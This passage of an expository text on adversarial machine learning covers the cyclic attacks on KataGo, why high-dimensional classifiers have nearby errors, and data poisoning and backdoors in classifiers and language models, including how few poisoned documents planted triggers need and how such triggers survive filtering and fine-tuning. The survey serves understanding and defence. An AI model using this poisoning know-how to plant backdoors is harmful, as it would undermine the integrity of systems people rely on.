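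KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, uses a neural network to suggest moves and predict who will win from a given position. That prediction is a form of classification. KataGo then searches possible continuations, and its search budget is the number of positions it examines per move. KataGo learned almost entirely by playing against itself. Before the attacks, there was reason to hope this would make it robust, because in idealised versions of self-play the program converges to a strategy that no opponent can exploit.

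*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes a program trained only to beat KataGo. The program played against fixed copies of KataGo, starting with early, weak versions and moving on to stronger ones as it improved, and it learned only from its own moves. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It could therefore test any position on that network, but it couldn't see the network's weights.

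The attacker's first strategy was to get KataGo to pass its turn too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the computer scoring rules. This won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search, and training the attacker took 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo. Wang and colleagues wrote a fixed rule that stops KataGo from passing when that could still change the result. The attacker lost the next 1,000 games, and KataGo remained about as strong as before.

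The researchers trained a new attacker against the protected version of KataGo, and it found a different weakness. The attacker lets KataGo build a chain of stones that loops around some of the attacker's stones, then surrounds the loop and captures it. For most of the game, KataGo's network estimates its chance of winning at over 99%. The estimate often falls sharply only one move before the capture, when it is too late to save the loop.

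This cyclic attack won all 1,048 games against the protected KataGo when KataGo played without search. It won 95.7% of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, which makes KataGo much stronger than any human. The attack still won 72% of 50 games against the unprotected version at ten million positions per move, which takes over an hour per move on good consumer hardware. The attacker loses to human amateurs, and training it took about 14% as much compute as training KataGo.

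One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied the attacker's games and learned to play the strategy without a computer. He won more than 90% of his games against a highly ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a professional would almost never lose to anyone.

Other Go programs have the same weakness. Without further training, the attacker won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, and people have used the strategy to beat several more. This suggests that separately trained networks with similar designs and training can make the same mistakes on inputs unlike their training data.

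### Three attempts to defend KataGo

In December 2022, KataGo's developer began adding positions with cyclic groups to its training. Self-play games started from such positions 0.08% of the time at first, and later a few tenths of a percent of the time. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 50 games against KataGo, with KataGo's search budget set to only 32 positions. But after the attacker trained more against the new version, it won 47% of games with KataGo's budget at 4,096 positions, still by capturing cyclic groups.

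*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean et al., 2024) tested this defence and two others on later versions of KataGo. One of the others was nine rounds of adversarial training. In each round, an attacker learned to beat the current defender, and the defender then learned to beat that attacker by playing 18% of its games against it and the rest against itself.

For the other defence, Tseng and colleagues trained a vision transformer instead of a convolutional network like KataGo's. A convolutional network combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board. KataGo's developer had suggested that such a network might learn a local method for judging whether a group is safe that fails on large loops. A vision transformer can relate distant parts of the board directly. Tseng and colleagues estimated that, with enough search, theirs played at the level of top human professionals.

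They then trained new attackers against each defence. One result in the table, for the December 2023 network with the larger search budget, comes from *Beyond the Board* (2024), a summary of the same research.

| Defence | Attack | Positions searched per move by the defender | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added positions, December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| Added positions, December 2023 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 27% |
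| Added positions, December 2023 | "Gift" | 512 | 91% |
| Added positions, May 2024 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training | Cyclic, final attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of training | Cyclic, new attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of training | Cyclic, new attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences did make attacks harder. After nine rounds, the defender beat every earlier attacker, and the new attacker could hardly beat it once the defender searched 4,096 positions per move. But the final attacker from those rounds still won 42% of games against a defender with a much larger search budget, although the attacker's training had taken only 26% as much compute as the defender's. Tseng and colleagues found it easy to defend against any fixed attack, but a new attacker could usually find a variation that still worked.

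These variations, such as a change in the size of the loop or the shape of the stones inside it, are minor to a person, and a human player who understands one can easily deal with the others. Networks trained on many examples did not generalise in the same way. Even without adjustment, the original attacker won 2.5% of games against the vision transformer when it searched 512 positions per move. This makes the convolutional design an unlikely cause, although a much larger transformer might still behave differently. A related study cited by Tseng and colleagues found that a mixture of the two designs was more robust but still vulnerable.

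### Why self-play left the gap

In a discussion of *Beyond the Board*, KataGo's developer explained that cyclic groups are rare in self-play, so the program has too little data to learn how to handle them. Fights between large groups also vary enormously, because the outcome can depend on the size of the loop, the empty points inside it, the safety of the stones it surrounds, and whether it is in a race to capture another group. Self-play covers ordinary versions of these fights reasonably well, but what the network learns from them doesn't carry over to loops well enough to stop an attacker, who needs to find only one case the network gets wrong.

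Self-play may also keep such a gap open. The program trains on games in which the same network plays both sides. If that network wrongly rates a cyclic group as safe, neither side is likely to attack it, and few games will reveal the mistake. Tseng and colleagues similarly suggest that playing only against an equal that reasons the same way may discourage exploration. They propose training against a varied population of opponents as a possible remedy.

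Missing data can't be the whole explanation, because human beginners can learn to defend against the attack from a few examples. The blind spot also depends on what the network infers from the games it has seen, as with the underspecified image classifiers.

The "gift" attack shows this more clearly. KataGo gives away two stones, apparently predicting that it can capture one back, but the superko rule forbids that capture because it would repeat an earlier board position. According to the developer's comment on *Beyond the Board*, the exact form of this rule makes no difference in more than 99.9% of positions, and the shape the attack uses is common and normally harmless. The network's input indicates that the capture is illegal, but its predictions in these positions don't change when the superko rule does. Jacobsen and colleagues found that image classifiers also ignored useful information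 when something else already predicted the training labels.

### Go programs in 2026

KataGo has continued to improve since those tests. Its public training log records a new and very strong large network in April 2026 but no test of it against cyclic attacks. The analysis service AI Sensei reports in *Transformers are here* that KataGo has also released a transformer-based network that makes fewer mistakes in complicated fights. The report doesn't show whether this network can handle cyclic groups, and the vision transformer experiment gives some reason to doubt that it can.

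Recent testimony suggests that the weakness remains, though it is not a controlled test. In August 2026 the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), quoted Ke Jie, a former world champion who lost 3–0 to the program AlphaGo in 2017, as saying that people can now beat the best Go programs by deliberately playing chaotic, foolish-looking moves, even after giving the program nine stones. He said researchers first discovered this by pitting very weak programs against strong ones, which matches the history of the cyclic attack.

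Ordinary play is still much less effective. *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수* (강, 2026) reports that Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo by two games to one in July 2026. Shin started with a two-stone advantage and KataGo had only 20 seconds per move, according to the Chinese newspaper 羊城晚报 in *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). He won the second game by protecting that early lead and avoiding unnecessary fights.

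## Why the nearest error is so close

The cyclic attack on KataGo leads the game into positions that self-play rarely produces, but attacks on image classifiers usually stay much closer to ordinary data. Szegedy and colleagues found an error right next to every image they tried, although random noise almost twice as large caused none. Because images have thousands of dimensions, a classifier can be right on nearly all of them and still have an error beside nearly every one, which would be odd in two or three dimensions.

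### From errors in noise to distance

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, start from errors that occur without an attacker. Suppose a classifier gets an image right but gets a share μ of many noisy copies wrong, where each copy has independent normal noise with standard deviation σ added to every pixel value. If the boundary between right and wrong answers is flat near the image, μ and σ determine the distance from the image to the boundary.

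Only the noise in one direction matters, the direction that leads straight to the boundary. Along any single direction, the noise is a normal variable with standard deviation σ, however many dimensions the image has. A copy crosses the boundary when this one number exceeds the distance d, so μ = Φ(−d/σ), where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. The distance is therefore

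d = −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ)

With an error rate of 1%, Φ⁻¹(0.01) is about −2.33. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and σ is 0.1, the nearest error is about 0.23 away. The noise is much longer, about σ√n for n pixel values.

| Input | Number of values | Typical length of the noise | Distance to the nearest error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three values | 3 | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.7 |
| CIFAR-10 image | 3,072 | 5.54 | 0.23 | 24 |
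| Colour photograph, 224 by 224 pixels | 150,528 | 38.8 | 0.23 | 167 |

Nearly all of the noise goes in directions that don't affect the answer, while an attacker can put the whole change into the one direction that does. In the photograph, a change of length 0.23 spread evenly over all the values alters each by about 0.0006, or 15% of one brightness step on a scale of 255 steps. The noise typically alters each value by about 25 steps.

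The formula also shows how hard it is to move the boundary farther away. To double the distance at this noise level, the error rate must fall from 1 in 100 to less than 2 in a million. To reach a distance of 1, it must fall to about 1 in 10²³.

Real boundaries are not flat, so Ford and colleagues checked the formula on several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. For each test image, they found the noise level that caused 1% errors, then compared the predicted distance to the nearest error with the smallest distance at which projected gradient descent could find one. The two distances were close for most images. In one example, noise with σ = 0.08 made a network classify a panda as a miniature poodle 0.1% of the time. The formula predicts a "poodle" error at a distance of 0.246, and the attack found one at 0.189. But an attack that could aim for any wrong class found an error at 0.024, so a prediction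 based on the noise errors for one class can be much larger than the distance to the nearest error of any kind.

The formula was least accurate for adversarially trained networks, whose errors were somewhat further away than it predicts. On MNIST, one such network resisted small changes better than an ordinary network but did no better on noisy images. The link between the two kinds of error is therefore strong but has exceptions.

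### Why random testing misses nearby errors

Adding noise to test images is a poor way to find such errors. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues measured how poor in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers* (2023). They trained networks to tell pairs of CIFAR-10 classes apart, then attacked the networks. For a typical pair, the attack could fool the network on 90% of test images. They then tried 2,000 random changes to each of these images, with each change no larger than a set multiple of the size of the successful attack.

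Random changes up to twice as long as the attack caused errors on only 0.17% of the vulnerable images. The share rose to 2.6% at five times the length and 41% at ten times. For a standard ImageNet network, it was 2.5% at ten times the length. Sutton and colleagues prove that when the decision boundary is flat, the chance that a random change causes an error falls exponentially with the number of dimensions.

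Random noise would find errors even less often if the boundary were flat. In 3,072 dimensions, fewer than one in 10 million random changes ten times as large as the distance to a flat boundary should cross it. The higher observed rates suggest that real boundaries bend towards the images in places, or that the attack missed some nearer errors. Either way, testing with random noise will make a classifier look far safer than it is against an attacker who follows the gradient.

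Training on noisy images gives limited protection against attack. Ford and colleagues found that it made networks moderately more robust, while Sutton and colleagues found no significant improvement and a large loss of accuracy.

### The best possible shape for a set of errors

The calculation so far depends on a flat boundary, and one might hope that a better-shaped boundary would keep errors further away. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality rules this out for noisy images. Among all sets that contain a given share of a normal distribution, a half-space, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary, expands the least when we add all the points within some distance of it. For any classifier that gets a share μ of noisy copies wrong, with μ below one half, the median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error is therefore at most

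−σ · Φ⁻¹(μ)

The same expression now holds for every classifier. Bending the boundary or scattering the errors can only bring them closer to the typical noisy copy. Ford and colleagues measured five networks and found that the distances to the nearest error were close to this maximum, so the networks could hardly have been more robust on noisy images, given their error rates in noise. The inequality doesn't limit the distance from the original, noise-free image, which could in principle be greater.

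### Errors between two spheres

In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) found the same effect without added noise. Each input is a random point on one of two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.3, and the classifier has to tell which sphere the point is on. A simple rule that measures the distance from the centre never makes a mistake.

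The researchers trained a network with two hidden layers on 50 million points, and it made no errors on 20 million new ones. They then used gradients to search for errors, moving each point back onto its sphere after every step. The search found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from random points on the inner sphere. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. Unfamiliar inputs can't explain these errors, because the training distribution could have produced every one of the misclassified points.

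The explanation is that nearly all of a high-dimensional sphere's surface lies close to its equator, wherever we place the poles. On a sphere of radius 1 in three dimensions, a cap that covers 1% of the surface starts at a height of 0.98 above the equator, almost at the pole. In 500 dimensions, the same share of the surface starts at a height of only 0.10, so most points are a short step away from it. A cap is also the best case, since no other region of the same size is further from the rest of the sphere on average. From this, Gilmer and colleagues derive a limit of roughly

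average distance to the nearest error ≤ Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n

where μ is now the error rate on the inner sphere. Reducing the error rate from 1% to one in 10 million raises the limit only from 0.10 to 0.23. When the researchers trained three network designs on different amounts of data, the distances they measured were always close to the limit.

The limit applies only if the classifier makes some errors, and on this task it doesn't have to. One design, a quadratic network, computes

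α₁z₁² + α₂z₂² + … + α₅₀₀z₅₀₀² − 1

where z is the input after a rotation. It is perfect if every α lies between 1/1.3² ≈ 0.59 and 1. With unlimited training data, the network reached such a solution. With a million examples, most of its coefficients fell outside the range, yet its estimated error rate was far below one in a billion. For a random point, the coefficients that are too high and too low average out. An attacker can choose a point that lies mainly along the bad ones.

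Gilmer and colleagues also started a quadratic network from a perfect solution and trained it further on a million examples. The average loss fell, but within 1,000 training steps the network had errors that an attack could find. Training moved it away from a perfect rule because confident answers on typical points lower the loss, while errors this rare barely raise it.

### Limits that apply to every classifier

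*The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2018) generalises the argument to concentrated distributions, in which nearly every input is close to any set that holds at least half of the probability. If a classifier errs on 1% of such inputs, half of all inputs lie within a small distance of an error, and nearly all lie within a slightly larger distance.

For example, suppose an input is a list of 10,000 coin flips, and a classifier errs whenever there are more than 5,116 heads, which happens about 1% of the time. A typical list has about 5,000 heads, so an attacker can cause an error by turning 117 tails into heads, which changes 1.2% of the list. For a list of n flips, the number of changes needed grows with √n, so it becomes a smaller share of the list as n grows. But this example requires the flips to be independent, and neighbouring pixels in a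 photograph are not. Mahloujifar and colleagues left open whether natural images are concentrated.

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) make a different assumption in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* Their images fill the cube of all possible pixel values from 0 to 1, and no image in a class has a probability density above some limit U. If the classifier assigns a class to at most half of the cube, then a random image from that class is either misclassified or within ℓ₂ distance ε of a different answer, with probability at least

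1 − U · exp(−2πε²)/(2πε)

For a class spread evenly over half of the cube, U is 2, and 99.94% of its images are within a distance of 1 of an error. By comparison, two random images in a cube of 3,072 dimensions are about 22.6 apart.

Real photographs are much less spread out. If each pixel value in a class used only half of the brightness range, the class would fill a 2⁻³⁰⁷² share of the cube, and U would be at least 2³⁰⁷². The theorem would then guarantee nothing for ε below about 18.4, although two typical images in the class would be only about 11.3 apart if it were evenly spread. The theorem is also weak for the ℓ∞ budgets that most experiments use.

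The two theorems define errors differently. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) explains that Shafahi and colleagues count any change in the classifier's answer as an error, while the other approach counts only answers that are wrong for the altered input. Under the first definition, even a perfect classifier has adversarial examples near the true border between two classes.

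Neither theorem shows that high dimension alone brings errors close. Shafahi and colleagues enlarged MNIST images by replacing each pixel with a block of identical pixels. They proved that this leaves the fundamental limit unchanged, because the change needed to fool every classifier grows in proportion to the length of the image. Tanay and Griffin (2016) found much the same in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*. When they enlarged handwritten 3s and 7s from 28 by 28 pixels to 200 by 200, the changes needed to fool a linear classifier looked just as large to a person.

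The variety of the images matters more. MNIST images enlarged to 56 by 56 pixels have about as many values as CIFAR-10 images, and both datasets have ten classes. But attacks were far more successful on CIFAR-10, with or without adversarial training. Shafahi and colleagues suggest that its more complex images lower the fundamental limit. They call the question of inevitability "ill-posed" because the answer depends on the data, the attacker and the measure of distance.

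These theorems also don't depend on learning. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) applies the same kind of argument to untrained networks with random weights. A hand-written rule with the same error rate on the same inputs would face the same limits. Where the limits hold, they are a reason to distrust any rule that is sometimes wrong, whether it was learned or written by hand.

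### How much of the vulnerability the data force

Gilmer and colleagues found early evidence that real images restrict the distance to the nearest error less than spheres do. One half-space contains 1% of MNIST images but is 6.59 away from the average image. A convolutional network with a 0.7% error rate had errors at an average distance of only 1.3. Errors confined to a region like that half-space would have been about five times as far away.

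Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019) turned this idea into a general method in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*. They search for the least harmful error region, one that contains at least a set share of the images and has as few others as possible within the perturbation budget. For ℓ∞ budgets, they draw boxes around the densest clusters of training images and treat everything outside the boxes as the error region. They then count the test images in and near this region and compare the results with those of an adversarially trained network.

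| Dataset and ℓ∞ budget | Best region found: errors before attack | Best region found: errors after attack | Trained network: errors before attack | Trained network: errors after attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 1.35% | 8.28% | 1.20% | 10.70% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 14.22% | 29.21% | 12.70% | 52.96% |

The MNIST network was already close to the best region found. On CIFAR-10, concentration could account for little more than half of the errors under attack, and it may account for much less, because a better search could find a better region. In *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021) used half-spaces to find one. For a classifier that gets about 5% of ordinary images wrong, they raised the robust accuracy that concentration is known to allow on CIFAR-10 from about 82% to over 93% at the same budget.

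This is strong evidence that the images don't make the vulnerability of current networks unavoidable. It doesn't show that anyone can train a less vulnerable one, because a learning algorithm may be unable to produce a classifier whose errors all lie in the chosen region. The region may also look nothing like the errors that classifiers make. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) addresses this second problem by also accounting for how uncertain the labels in the region are.

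One explanation for the rest of the vulnerability, from Tanay and Griffin, is that training can put a boundary closer to the data than it needs to be. Suppose one class lies at (−1, 0) and the other at (1, 0), so the second coordinate, x₂, is always 0. A classifier that uses the sign of x₁ has a boundary 1 away from both classes. One that uses the sign of x₁ + 10x₂ gives the same answers on all the data, but its boundary is only about 0.1 away.

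In their experiments with linear classifiers, a strong penalty on large weights kept the boundary from tilting in this way, while a weak penalty let the classifier overfit and become very easy to fool. Only fitted rules have this problem, because a programmer writing the rule by hand would have no reason to include x₂. The tilt doesn't require superposition, since it can occur even when every feature has its own dimension.

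### The comparison with human vision

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) observe in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* that the perturbations that fool networks don't fool people classifying the same photographs. If people really make no errors on images so close to ordinary photographs, the photographs themselves can't make such errors inevitable.

But the comparison isn't quite fair, because researchers use a network's gradient to attack it, and nobody can compute the gradient of a person's answer. Showing people an image made to fool a network tests only whether the attack transfers to them. An image's true class is also usually whatever people see in it, so an alteration that changes most people's answers counts as a change of class. For example, when most people read an altered MNIST digit as a different digit, Tramèr and colleagues treated the new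 reading as correct, not as a human error.

Ford and colleagues cite earlier work showing that people classify noisy images distinctly better than networks do, which is some indirect evidence that human errors are further away. The isoperimetric inequality applies to people too, so for the typical noisy copy of a photograph, with σ = 0.1, to be at least 1 away from any human error, people would have to misclassify fewer than about one copy in 10²³. That is plausible for a clear photograph, because noise at this level doesn't hide its subject, but no experiment could confirm it. Human vision is therefore good evidence that a classifier can resist the attacks that work on today's networks, but weaker evidence that it can have no nearby errors at all.

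### How much of image space a network assigns to a class

Salvatore and colleagues propose that errors are close because each class takes up far too much of the space of possible images. They define a network's perceptual manifold for a class such as "cat" as the set of all images, meaningful or not, to which the network gives that class a probability above 90%. To sample from this set, they start with uniform random noise and follow the gradient to raise the probability of "cat" until it passes 90%, keeping every pixel value between 0 and 1.

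They then estimate the set's dimension. Strictly speaking, it has as many dimensions as the image, since a tiny change in any direction keeps the probability above 90%. The useful quantity is the number of directions in which the samples vary substantially. Salvatore and colleagues measure this with the participation ratio,

(Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ²

where the λᵢ are the variances of the samples along a set of perpendicular directions, the eigenvectors of their covariance matrix. If the samples vary equally in ten directions and not at all in the others, the ratio is 10.

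For a standard CIFAR-10 network with 94.78% clean accuracy and no robust accuracy, the participation ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, compared with about 10 for real images of a single class. A second method, based on the distances between neighbouring samples, gave at least 500 for the network and about 20 for real images. For a standard ImageNet network, the participation ratio was over 130,000 out of a possible 150,528, compared with about 20 for real images. The samples looked like static. CLIP, a model that matches images to text, gave similar results even when the text was a string of random letters.

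To show why high dimension should bring a class closer to other images, Salvatore and colleagues replace the set with a d-dimensional ellipsoid at a random position in a D-dimensional cube. The expected squared distance from a random image to it is about

(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²

where R is the root-mean-square radius of the ellipsoid. The difference between two random pixel values has a variance of 1/6. The ellipsoid can't make up any of the difference in the D − d directions it doesn't extend into, so each of these adds 1/6 to the squared distance. In the other d directions, the random image is typically √(d/6) from the centre, and only the part beyond R counts. In their CIFAR-10 example, the squared distance falls from about 500 for a low-dimensional ellipsoid to about 50 for one with all 3,072 dimensions.

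The toy model gets the direction of the effect right but not its size. An attack that changes every pixel value by 8/255 has a squared length of only 3, so it would usually be too short to reach even the full-dimensional ellipsoid.

The main test compared 18 CIFAR-10 networks with different levels of robust accuracy. The more robust a network was, the lower the dimension of its classes and the further they were from random noise. The ratio was still about 250 for the most robust networks, far above the 10 for real images. One of these networks had a robust accuracy of 71%, over 20 percentage points below the level Prescott and colleagues found the data allow. In the most robust networks, some samples from the classes with the lowest dimensions looked like real horses, dogs or deer. The same trend appeared on ImageNet.

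A correlation across 18 networks makes the theory more credible, especially since nobody had trained the networks to have a low dimension, but it can't show that a high dimension causes the vulnerability. Most robust networks are robust because of adversarial training, which pushes class boundaries away from the training images and could lower the dimension as a side effect.

The sampling method also means the two measurements aren't independent. All the samples start as random noise, and a million images of pure noise would have a participation ratio of about 3,063. The figure of 3,060 may therefore show mainly that the samples barely had to move before the network gave a confident answer. If so, the figure reflects distance and can't independently explain why the distance is small. A stronger test would lower a network's dimension without adversarial training and check whether its robust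 accuracy rises.

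## Attackers who write part of the training data

An attacker who can't find a useful pattern in the training data may be able to add one. Training fits a rule to the examples regardless of who supplied them, and many developers collect examples from users or the public web. Any system fitted to data that outsiders can write to, from a spam filter to a database index, is open to poisoning.

An attacker who poisons the training data by flipping enough labels lowers the classifier's accuracy on everything, and the owner will probably notice. A backdoor is harder to notice. The survey *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) describes backdoors as attacks that cause a chosen error when the input contains a trigger but preserve accuracy on inputs without it. The trigger can be a word, a writing style or a faint pattern in an image.

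### Why a rare trigger is cheap to learn

The two-part code for 1,000 emails, with its rule "spam if it contains *winner*" and its list of 20 exceptions, shows why training would adopt a backdoor. Suppose an attacker adds ten spam emails that contain both "winner" and the rare word "heliotrope", labelled legitimate. The rule gets all ten wrong, and listing them as exceptions would add about 53 bits to the message. Adding "but legitimate if it contains *heliotrope*" to the rule takes only about 17 bits, 16 for the word and one for the class, so the shorter description of the poisoned data includes the backdoor.

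Four poisoned emails would have been enough, because listing four more exceptions takes about 22 bits. The number of poisoned emails needed hardly depends on the amount of clean data. If the original rule misclassifies 2% of emails, each further exception takes between five and six bits, whether there are a thousand emails or a million. The share of poisoned emails doesn't matter as long as the trigger is rare enough that clean emails don't contradict the new clause.

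The test score won't reveal the backdoor either. If one ordinary email in 100,000 contains "heliotrope", a test set of 10,000 probably won't include the word, so the test will miss the backdoor as it would any other rare blind spot. If the test set comes from the same poisoned source, letting the attacker's emails through even raises the filter's score.

A defender could instead look for words that appear suspiciously often with one label. *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (2026) describes earlier work that removes such words, and notes that this approach works only for classification because it needs labels. Harmless words can also look suspicious. When half of all emails are legitimate, a neutral word that occurs in four emails has a 1 in 16 chance of occurring only in legitimate ones.

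### How many documents it takes to poison a language model

Neural networks don't search for the shortest description, so how many examples they need has to be found by experiment. The largest such experiments use language models. These models repeatedly solve a classification problem by assigning a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of one), given the text so far. Developers first pretrain a model on a huge amount of text, much of it from the web, and then fine-tune it on a smaller set of examples.

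Earlier studies assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the pretraining data, which would be an enormous amount of text for a large model. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether the attacker needs a fixed number of documents instead. They pretrained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, giving the larger models proportionally more clean text. They tried to plant a backdoor that would make a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

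The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest model's. Souly and colleagues measured success by the rise in perplexity, which is higher when text is harder to predict. A rise of 50 meant the text was noticeably degraded, and the trigger caused a rise of over 200.

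They also continued pretraining a 6.9-billion-parameter model on data that included poisoned examples, which planted a backdoor that made it switch from English to German. They varied the share of poisoned data from 0.1% to 5%, and the attack's success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. In a related test, a poisoned version scored within about one percentage point of the original on standard benchmarks.

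Their fine-tuning experiments are closer to ordinary classification, because the model had to either refuse or comply with each request. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the number of poisoned examples needed. One model was trained on 1,000 examples, 100 of which were poisoned. It refused every harmful request without the trigger and complied with 96% of those with it. It also complied with 7% of requests that had a similar but incorrect trigger.

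These backdoors were simple, with a fixed phrase as the trigger and an easily recognised change in output. Souly and colleagues left open whether more complex behaviour takes more data. Further training on clean data slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor, and fine-tuning the model to answer German questions in English almost eliminated it. But that fine-tuning targeted the behaviour the attacker had planted, which a real defender might not know.

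### When the number of examples matters

Later work suggests that the number of poisoned examples needed depends on the behaviour being planted. *SilentCall* (2026) planted backdoors in agents, which are models that act by using software tools. In 161 fine-tuning runs on a model with 4 billion parameters, no backdoor became reliable with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, and success became common only at around 1,000. As in the earlier experiments, adding clean data didn't prevent the backdoor. It helped hide the backdoor by teaching the model to behave normally without the trigger.

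Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, found a case where the percentage of poisoned examples does matter. They used fine-tuning data to give models a general fondness for a target such as Catholicism, with no trigger. Poisoning 2,000 examples out of 5,000 worked as well as poisoning 4,000 out of 10,000. One likely reason is that clean examples rarely contain a trigger, so training on them doesn't weaken a backdoor, but it does weaken a general preference.

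### Larger models and further training

Developers usually train a model further after pretraining, which might remove a backdoor. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) poisoned 0.1% of a 100-billion-token pretraining set, then used only clean data to turn the resulting models into agents that run commands on a computer. They counted an attack as successful if the agent issued the attacker's command in at least one of 32 attempts.

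| Model size | Trigger: ordinary text | Trigger: rare string |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion parameters | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion parameters | 92.7% | 10.5% |

The models never issued the command on a separate set of ordinary prompts. After pretraining, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for a clean model. These backdoors lasted better than Souly and colleagues' did, but Hu and colleagues also used over 200 times as many poisoned tokens. When they reduced the poison to 2,500 documents, the rare string still worked on 1.4% of prompts, though this result comes from a single training run.

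Other studies also found larger models easier to poison. In *Semantic Consensus Decoding* (2026), the average success rate of attacks on code-writing models rose from 79% at 0.5 billion parameters to 94% at 14 billion. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026), a model with 7 billion parameters needed fewer poisoned examples than one with 1.5 billion.

However, *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) found that clean fine-tuning removed more of the poison's effect in larger models. About 40% of the effect remained in a model with 65 million parameters, and under 15% in one with 709 million. The researchers had planted a preference for one company over another, with no trigger, which may have made it easier for clean training to remove. The largest models in all these experiments are much smaller than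 the leading commercial ones.

### Filtering the data

Poisoned text can affect a model only if it reaches the training set. Graf and colleagues simulated how often text planted in public comments would do so. They detected comments on 3.4% of a sample of crawled web pages. The planted text survived extraction from the page 71.9% of the time, and 5.5% of the remaining pages passed the quality filters. Multiplying these gives a 0.13% chance that an attempt on a random page succeeds, so an attacker would need roughly 190,000 attempts to get 250 documents into the data.

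Some developers also have a model rewrite the text before training. In Graf and colleagues' tests, this removed gibberish poison but preserved about two-thirds of planted claims. So the gibberish attack, which worked in the largest pretraining experiments, may be one of the easier ones to stop.

If a small, fixed number of poisoned documents is enough for an attack to work, a filter has to be extremely accurate. One that catches 99.9% of poisoned documents still lets 250 through if the attacker plants 250,000. *AI Integrity* (2026) estimates that an attacker facing such a filter would need 287 million poisoned tokens, which is only 0.00029% of the assumed training data.

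Some poisoned data may be impossible to recognise one example at a time. Draganov and colleagues tested 11 defences that work on the training data. One used a language model that knew exactly how the attack worked to remove suspicious examples, and another used a model to paraphrase every answer. None of the defences consistently stopped the attack. In most tests the whole dataset was poisoned, so the results apply more to datasets from an untrusted supplier than to clean datasets with a few bad examples.

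Audits of the finished model sometimes caught this attack, but they did worse when the behaviour needed a trigger. *ToxScreen* (2026) also found that some backdoored models had unusual scores on truthfulness tests or became easier to jailbreak. A backdoor can therefore change a model's ordinary behaviour, but defenders can't rely on such changes to detect it.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can detect

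A company that trains a classifier for someone else has more power than a person who contributes data. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays a firm to train a loan classifier. A dishonest firm could secretly train it so that tiny changes to an application, such as to the last digits of the amount requested, guarantee approval. The firm could then charge applicants for telling them which changes to make. The bank's accuracy tests would not reveal the scheme.

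"Undetectable" here means that no efficient algorithm can distinguish the backdoored classifier from an honestly trained one with more than a negligible advantage over guessing. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows at most polynomially with the size of the problem. In the black-box version, the algorithm can only submit inputs and see the outputs. In the white-box version, it can also examine every weight.

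Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a trainer can add a black-box undetectable backdoor to any classifier. Their construction uses digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The backdoored classifier checks whether part of the input is a valid signature for the rest, and changes its answer if it is. Finding such an input without the key would mean forging a signature. The proof assumes only the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. However, someone who reads the classifier's code might notice the check.

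The white-box result covers a simpler kind of network, which computes

h(x) = sign of Σ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ))

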